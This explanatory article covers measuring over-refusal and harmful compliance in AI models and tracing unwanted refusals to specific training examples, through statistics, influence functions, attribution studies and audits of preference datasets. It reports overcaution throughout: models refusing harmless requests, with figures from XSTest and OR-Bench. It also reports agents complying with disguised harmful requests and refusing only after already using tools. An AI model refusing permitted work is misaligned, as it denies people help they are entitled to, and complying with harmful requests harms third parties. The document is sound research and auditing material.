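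The software around the model also affects these results. GPT-5.5 completed 28.1% of the risky-looking permitted tasks in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and 36.6% in OpenClaw, which pushes the model to keep using tools until it has finished. Safety was about the same in both. Yang and colleagues also trained a small module that revises an agent's reasoning just before it acts. Across ten systems, it raised completion of the permitted tasks by 18.2 points on average and safe handling of the disguised forbidden ones by 5.4. Developers should test the assembled product, because results for the model alone may not carry over.

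On 3 December, the testing company Arena published a ranking that includes newer models but measures only harmful compliance. According to 凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site Ifeng, Arena gave 15 open models 735 dangerous requests drawn from real conversations, five times each. The models complied in about 15% of runs on average. Inkling 2 Small had the lowest rate, at 3.6%, followed by Kimi K3.1 Pro at 8.4%, and MiniMax M3.1 Flash had the highest, at 44.2%. Without a matching set of harmless tasks, nobody can tell whether Inkling distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones or just refuses more of everything.

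Arena's repeated runs show how blurred the boundary is. MiniMax complied with 44.2% of requests on a single attempt, and with 68.3% at least once in five attempts. If it had the same 44.2% chance of complying with every request, the five-attempt figure would be about 95%. The lower figure means that it consistently refuses some requests and repeatedly complies with others, with an unstable group in between. A single run per request could not separate these groups.

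In 29.5% of cases, a model refused only after it had used a tool. A test that checks only the final message would miss the tool use and count these cases as clean refusals.

### How many test requests are enough

Suppose one model refuses 4% of harmless requests and another refuses 6%. With n requests per model, the standard error of the difference is

√[(0.04 × 0.96 + 0.06 × 0.94)/n]

For the 250 harmless requests in XSTest, the standard error of the difference is 1.95 percentage points. A 2-point difference, or 15 refusals instead of 10, is about one standard error, so chance could easily produce it. For 1,539 requests, the number of test pairs in the political study, the standard error is 0.78 points. The same difference is then about two and a half standard errors, which is reasonably good evidence that it is real. To have an 80% chance of detecting such a difference at the usual 5% significance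 level, a developer would need about 1,900 requests per model.

Giving both models the same requests can reduce that number, because only the requests they treat differently affect the comparison. If the second model refuses the same 10 XSTest requests as the first and 5 more, all 5 differences point the same way, which would have a 1 in 16 chance of happening if the models were equally cautious. If the 10 requests the first model refuses and the 15 the second refuses don't overlap, the evidence is as weak as before.

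Similar requests have the opposite effect. Suppose a generator writes the 1,539 requests in groups of ten on the same subtopic, and results within a group have a correlation of 0.2. The requests then give only as much information as about 550 independent ones, and the difference shrinks to about one and a half standard errors. Sampling 20 responses to each request gives a better estimate of how often the model refuses those particular requests, but a developer who wants to know about the whole topic has to write requests on more subtopics.

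## Tracing refusals back to training examples

If tests show that a model refuses the closed-room question and others like it, even though the household-products rule requires an answer, someone has to find out which training examples caused the refusals. The cause could be a few dozen old refusals about bleach, thousands of correct refusals about poison, or something in an unrelated part of the data, and each needs a different fix.

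### Changing the labels and retraining

The most direct test is to change the suspected examples, train the model again and check whether the refusals stop. Suppose a developer suspects 200 preference pairs about household products where annotators disagreed and the final label favored the refusal. The developer trains the model once with these pairs flipped and once with them removed, then does the same with 200 random pairs whose labels favor a refusal, as a comparison. Preference pairs suit this test because flipping one only means swapping its two responses, whereas a supervised example would need a new response.

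Random pairs cover many topics, so almost any 200 household examples would affect household requests more than random pairs would. For a fair comparison, the developer also needs a group of 200 clear refusals about household products. With the original data, that makes seven versions. Training each with the same five random seeds takes 35 runs, with a new random group for each seed. Some of these models will learn to help poisoners, so they must stay in the test environment.

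The refusal rates in this table are invented to show how to read the result. All the test requests are new to the model.

| Change to 200 pairs | Borderline household requests refused | Plainly harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 98% |
| Disputed, removed | 41% | 98% |
| Clear household, removed | 57% | 97% |
| Random, removed | 59% | 98% |
| Disputed, flipped | 22% | 97% |
| Clear household, flipped | 38% | 84% |
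| Random, flipped | 52% | 90% |

In this experiment, removing the disputed pairs lowers refusals by 19 points, about six times as much as removing clear pairs on the same topic. That would show more directly than any other experiment whether disputed pairs have a disproportionate influence. The runs with flipped labels are harder to compare, because a wrong label has a larger effect on a clear case, but they show how much refusals depend on the developer's choice of label.

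The number of seeds determines how small an effect the test can detect. In the political study, changing only the seed sometimes moved refusal rates by several points. If the differences between paired runs have a standard deviation of 4 points, five seeds give a margin of error of about 5 points and ten seeds about 3. With five seeds, the developer could easily detect the 19-point effect but could not tell the 3-point effect from zero.

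Nobody seems to have published this full design. The closest experiment is in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, where Lyu and Rahmani (2026) labelled 443 preference pairs in two ways. In one, Llama 3.3 70B recorded simple facts about each request and response, and fixed rules turned those facts into a label. In the other, the same model judged the responses directly. The two sets of labels favoured opposite responses in 93 pairs. Lyu and Rahmani then trained Google's Gemma 4 12B on each set, using the same five seeds.

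With the judge's labels, the model refused 45.6% of the harmless requests in OR-Bench-Hard, compared with 40.5% with the rule-based labels. The 95% interval for the difference is 4.7 to 5.5 percentage points, but it covers only variation between seeds. The model refused about 85% of toxic requests with either set of labels. Reversing 93 labels therefore changed refusals near the boundary and had no detectable effect on plainly harmful requests, as the theory predicts for borderline examples. But Lyu and Rahmani didn't reverse 93 random labels for comparison, so any 93 might have had the same effect. The disputes were also between two automated methods, and people might have found many of the pairs easy to label.

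### Estimating influence without retraining

Retraining can test a suspicion, but nobody can retrain a large model once for every example. Influence functions estimate the result instead. Let f be a measure of the behaviour in question, such as the average log-probability of a refusal over a set of test requests. The influence of training example z on f is

I(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

where θ stands for the model's parameters, L is the loss on the example, and H is the Hessian, a table of how sharply the total training loss curves in each direction. The formula is easiest to read from right to left. Training on z pushes the parameters in the direction −∇L. H⁻¹ turns this push into a movement, which is small where the rest of the data holds the parameters firmly and larger where it doesn't. ∇f then turns the movement into a change in refusals. A positive score means that giving z more weight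 would make refusals more likely.

Suppose a model has one parameter, training example z pushes it upwards with a strength of 3, the curvature is 6, and each unit increase in the parameter adds 2 to f. The score for z is 2 × 3/6 = 1. Removing one example out of N changes its weight by −1/N, so removing z from a dataset of 1,000 would lower f by about 0.001.

For a model with 7 billion parameters, H would have 49 billion billion entries. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a common approximation called EK-FAC. EK-FAC treats each layer separately and replaces its part of H with two smaller tables, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. It then uses measured gradients to correct the curvature in each direction. For a layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, this reduces 256 trillion entries to about 48 million.

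The other approximations remain however accurately the formula is computed. It describes a tiny change in an example's weight once training has converged, but developers stop training before then and want to change whole groups of examples. And f usually measures the probability of particular refusals, which may differ from the ones the model writes.

### Deleting influential examples and rewriting them

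Luo and colleagues tested the effects of changing training data based on these scores. Most of their experiments looked at a related behaviour, declining to answer questions that have no known answer. In four models of 1 to 7 billion parameters, replacing the responses in influential examples had strong and lasting effects, while deleting the examples or doubling their weight had weak effects that sometimes went in the wrong direction.

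They then studied refusals of harmful requests in OLMo2-7B, an open model. They took 64,000 examples from a public fine-tuning dataset and scored each by its estimated effect on refusals of 300 separate harmful requests. They replaced the responses in either the 1,600 highest-scoring examples or 1,600 random ones, then trained the base model again. The new responses were drawn from either 100 stock refusals or 20 stock promises to comply. In the table, higher scores are better.

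| Change to 1,600 examples | WildJailbreak (disguised harmful) | HarmBench | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 84% | 52% |
| Influential, deleted | 78% | 83% | 47% |
| Random, deleted | 76% | 81% | 60% |
| Influential, rewritten as refusals | 88% | 86% | 25% |
| Random, rewritten as refusals | 80% | 84% | 50% |
| Influential, rewritten to comply | 33% | 42% | 25% |
| Random, rewritten to comply | 35% | 63% | 44% |

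Writing refusals into 2.5% of the data halved the XSTest score when the examples were chosen for their estimated influence, but hardly changed it when they were chosen at random. This is some of the best evidence that a small part of the data can cause a great deal of over-refusal. It doesn't establish that borderline cases do so, because the study didn't sort examples by how contested they were. When the study taught compliance instead, random examples did almost as much damage on WildJailbreak as influential ones.

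The XSTest score can't measure over-refusal alone, since it also fell when the rewriting taught compliance. But when the rewriting taught refusal, the model handled harmful requests better, so that drop must come mostly from refusing harmless ones. On the paper's other test of harmless requests, the score rose from 64% to 76% when the rewriting taught refusal and fell to 29% when it taught compliance. The score is therefore probably a refusal rate, which would mean over-refusal increased on this test too.

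Deleting examples may have so little effect because many similar ones remain and teach the same thing. An auditor who finds a wrong response among the high-scoring examples should therefore correct it instead of deleting the example. Finding the influential examples may also take less compute than expected. On the questions with no known answer, a ranking computed with a 1-billion-parameter model generally picked much better targets than chance for the three larger models.

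No attribution method works for every behaviour. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a method that measures how preference training changed a model's internal activity, then looks for training pairs whose two responses differ in a similar way. In earlier work by Xiao and Aranguri, filtering out the 30,000 top-ranked pairs reduced a form of harmful compliance triggered by distracting text by 63%. The same approach failed on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users. Filtering can only work if a limited set of examples causes the behaviour, and some behaviours may come from small effects across many examples that look neutral.

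### Tracing examples through a simple model of refusal

An influence score measures the size of a training example's effect but doesn't explain it. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) tries to explain the effect with a small, readable model of when Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct refuses.

They first trained a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that splits a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. Of its 12,288 features, they kept 75 that differed in average activity between harmful and harmless requests. One responds to requests for violent scenes, for example, and another to requests that characterize religious or ethnic groups. A ridge regression, which is a linear fit that penalises large weights, then predicts refusal from these features:

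w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀY

X holds the features' activity on each test request, Y holds the log-probability that the model begins its reply with "I can't", and λ sets the size of the penalty. Each weight in w measures how strongly a feature predicts refusal.

Next, Habibi and colleagues took one training step on a single request and response, and measured how the features and the refusal probabilities changed on all the test requests. If ΔX and ΔY are those changes, the weights change by about

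Δw ≈ (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ [ΔXᵀY + XᵀΔY − (ΔXᵀX + XᵀΔX)w]

They did this for 200 training pairs, half of them refusals of harmful requests and half answers to harmless ones. The formula separates an example's effect on how the model represents requests (ΔX) from its effect on how readily the model refuses requests it represents the same way (ΔY).

Many pairs affected features that had nothing to do with their content. Refusing to write a story about murdering a warthog pushed the feature for violent scenes towards refusal, as intended, but it also pushed the feature for religious and ethnic groups towards refusal and one for copyright permissions towards compliance. Refusing a crude question about male anatomy had its largest effect on a feature for ordinary informational requests. Habibi and colleagues suggest that this pair teaches the model to be less informative in general, but in their figures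 the shift was less than half a standard deviation above the average for all 200 pairs, which is not unusual.

The small model also predicts real refusals only modestly well. On a mix of harmful and harmless requests, it correctly predicted whether Llama would refuse 69.6% of the time, while always guessing "answer" would have been right 68.0% of the time. It beat guessing by more on a balanced set of harmful requests, where its accuracy was 63.9%, compared with 50% for guessing.

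To test whether the method could improve the data, the researchers removed pairs in two ways. An automatic rule removed 86 pairs that pushed refusal in the wrong direction more strongly than a typical pair with the opposite label. Separately, two of the researchers reviewed 48 suspicious refusals and removed 34 that did not clearly push any relevant feature in the right direction. The next table shows the results on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, with refusal counts calculated from the published precision and recall.

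| Training data | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 74 | 4 | 85.0% |
| All 200 pairs | 97 | 38 | 79.5% |
| 86 pairs removed by rule | 96 | 36 | 80.0% |
| 34 refusals removed after review | 96 | 28 | 84.0% |

Removing the 34 refusals improved accuracy by 4.5 points, almost entirely because the model refused fewer harmless requests. This may be simply because the reviewed set taught refusal less often, with 66 refusals and 100 answers, rather than because the right examples were removed. The automatic rule left a more even balance of 53 refusals and 61 answers, and it barely helped. Removing 34 random refusals would have shown how much the choice of examples contributed, and Habibi and colleagues say such a control is needed. They also trained each version only once, and a difference of 10 refusals in 100 is only about one and a half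 standard errors. The method looks promising for deciding which examples people should review, but these results don't justify letting it delete data unsupervised.

### Listing the words that lead to refusals

Sometimes an auditor can start from the wording of the refused requests. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) measured how far each of 71,583 words pushes a model towards refusal. They first added 24 harmful words, such as "bomb", and 24 neutral partners, such as "garden", to the ends of 96 requests. They then compared the model's internal state just before it responded to the harmful and neutral versions, and took the average difference as a single direction. Finally, they added each word to the ends of 48 harmless requests that the model tended to refuse and recorded how far the internal state shifted along that direction.

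Sexual terms, slurs and words for violent crimes increased the chance of refusal the most, while words about style, such as "poetic" and "whimsical", reduced it the most. Words such as "educational" and "professional" didn't reduce it, though the researchers had expected them to.

The list for Qwen3.5-4B, the model they studied most closely, predicted behaviour on new requests well. Appending words from the bottom 1% of the list lowered refusals by 16.5 points, and appending words from the top 1% raised them by 36.7. In eight models of up to 27 billion parameters, replacing the highest-ranked word in a harmless OR-Bench-Hard request with a milder synonym lowered refusals by 5 to 29 points, compared with 1 to 5 points for replacing an unimportant word. Only 60 words were in the top 1% for all eight models, so a developer needs a new list for each model.

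None of this shows that the words got their effect from safety training, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. The auditor still has to count how often each high-ranking word appears in refused and answered requests in the safety data. If 48 of the 50 requests containing "bleach" are refused, adding answered questions about bleach is an obvious fix to test. A word that is rare in the safety data probably got its effect elsewhere, perhaps from earlier training or from the harmless parts of harmful requests, which Xue and colleagues call refusal triggers. The list also shouldn't be used to make the model ignore alarming words, because replacing them in harmful requests lowered refusals too, by 8 to 23 points.

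### Audits of published datasets

An auditor can find many faults just by reading the data. In 2022 Anthropic released its Helpful and Harmless dataset, one of the first open collections of human preferences about safety. For the harmless part, crowdworkers tried to provoke a model into giving harmful responses, then marked which of two responses was more harmful. Anthropic deliberately gave them no definition of harm.

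Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, read about 4,200 of the responses that the crowdworkers had preferred. The crowdworkers were choosing the better of two responses, so a preferred response could still be bad. Only 11.8% of those read were proper refusals or explanations of the danger. In 44.5% the model had failed, for example by misunderstanding the request or writing nonsense, and 43.7% were harmful but less so than the alternative.

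They also trained three small, older models on the dataset. GPT-2 Large then refused 61% of XSTest's unsafe requests and 34% of its safe ones. On safe requests about discrimination, it refused 92% of those that mentioned African Americans and 20% of those with the word "older". Leaving out every training example whose prompt contained one of 50 identity terms lowered refusals to 49% of unsafe requests and 23% of safe ones. The gap between the two rates hardly changed, so on XSTest as a whole the model became less cautious without getting better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones. On the requests about discrimination, filtering did lower wrongful refusals for almost every group.

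Newer audits use language models to read far more examples. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to check 92,840 pairs from Anthropic's dataset and PKU-SafeRLHF, another widely used one. Only 11.8% had the combination the researchers wanted, a safe preferred response and an unsafe rejected one. In PKU-SafeRLHF, 82.2% of the preferred responses were unsafe. In Anthropic's data, 87.2% of the rejected responses were safe, so a model learns nothing about avoiding harm from most of those pairs.

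GPT-4o-mini rated 6.6% of the preferred responses in Anthropic's data unsafe, far below the 43.7% that Chehbouni and colleagues called harmful. The two audits may have covered different parts of the dataset, but a gap this large probably also reflects different standards. Published audits should include the instructions given to the auditors.

In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues at Google (2026) looked for contradictory labels in Anthropic's 160,800 training pairs. For each pair, they found the 15 most similar requests and gave each one, with its label, to a language model as an example. They flagged a pair if the examples made its own label much less likely, or if its label became plausible only with the examples. Gemini 3.1 Pro then compared each flagged pair with the example that contradicted it most. Flagged pairs contained 2.2 times as many confirmed errors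 as random ones. Correcting or removing them improved a retrained model's accuracy at ranking test pairs by only about half a percentage point. The study didn't measure refusals.

The method needs little compute to find contradictions, taking less than ten hours of GPU time for the whole dataset, but it could mistake good boundary pairs for contradictions. Song and colleagues protect unusual requests from deletion, but the requests in a boundary pair are similar by design, so a person should review them before anyone changes their labels.

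### The records an auditor needs

All these methods trace refusals to individual examples, and an auditor can judge an example only if someone recorded how it got its label. The rule-based method that Lyu and Rahmani tested is designed to keep that record. It stores ten facts about each request and response, such as the topic and whether the response is a refusal. Eight rules turn these facts into verdicts, and a fixed ranking of the verdicts decides which response is preferred. Lyu and Rahmani could recompute all 465 labels in their main dataset from the stored records, without running a language model again. An auditor who disagrees with a label can check whether the fault lies in a recorded fact, a rule or the ranking.

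Complete records can still contain wrong facts. Six people checked the method's reading of 200 requests. Judged against their most common answer, the model wrongly recorded 43 requests as asking for step-by-step instructions and missed none that did. On a sensitive topic, this mistake is enough for the rules to treat a refusal as justified and a substantive answer as harmful, so it can teach over-refusal. In another eight cases, all harmful requests about self-harm, the model declined to fill in the form. Developers should count these gaps by topic, along with the other requests that drop out of the data.

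Few examples need ten recorded facts, but every borderline one should have at least these. The entries are illustrations.

| Record | Entry for the closed-room question | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Source | User request from March 2026, with the earlier messages | Whether annotators had the same context as the model |
| Votes | 8 refuse, 5 answer, listed by annotator | Whether the case was contested or someone made a mistake |
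| Rule applied | Household-products rule, second version | Whether the label follows from the rule |
| Target response | General answer, written by a staff member | Whether the response leaves out the amounts |
| Version | Dataset version 14 | Which models learned from this label |
| Reversal | Changed from "refuse" to "answer" on 12 May 2026 | Which models learned the opposite |

With these records, the auditor could first check which dataset version was used to train the model that refuses the closed-room question. If that version is older than the reversal, the auditor can list the household examples whose labels have since changed, correct only those and retrain. The developer should keep the old labels alongside the new ones, because the old labels may still cause refusals in any model trained before 12 May.
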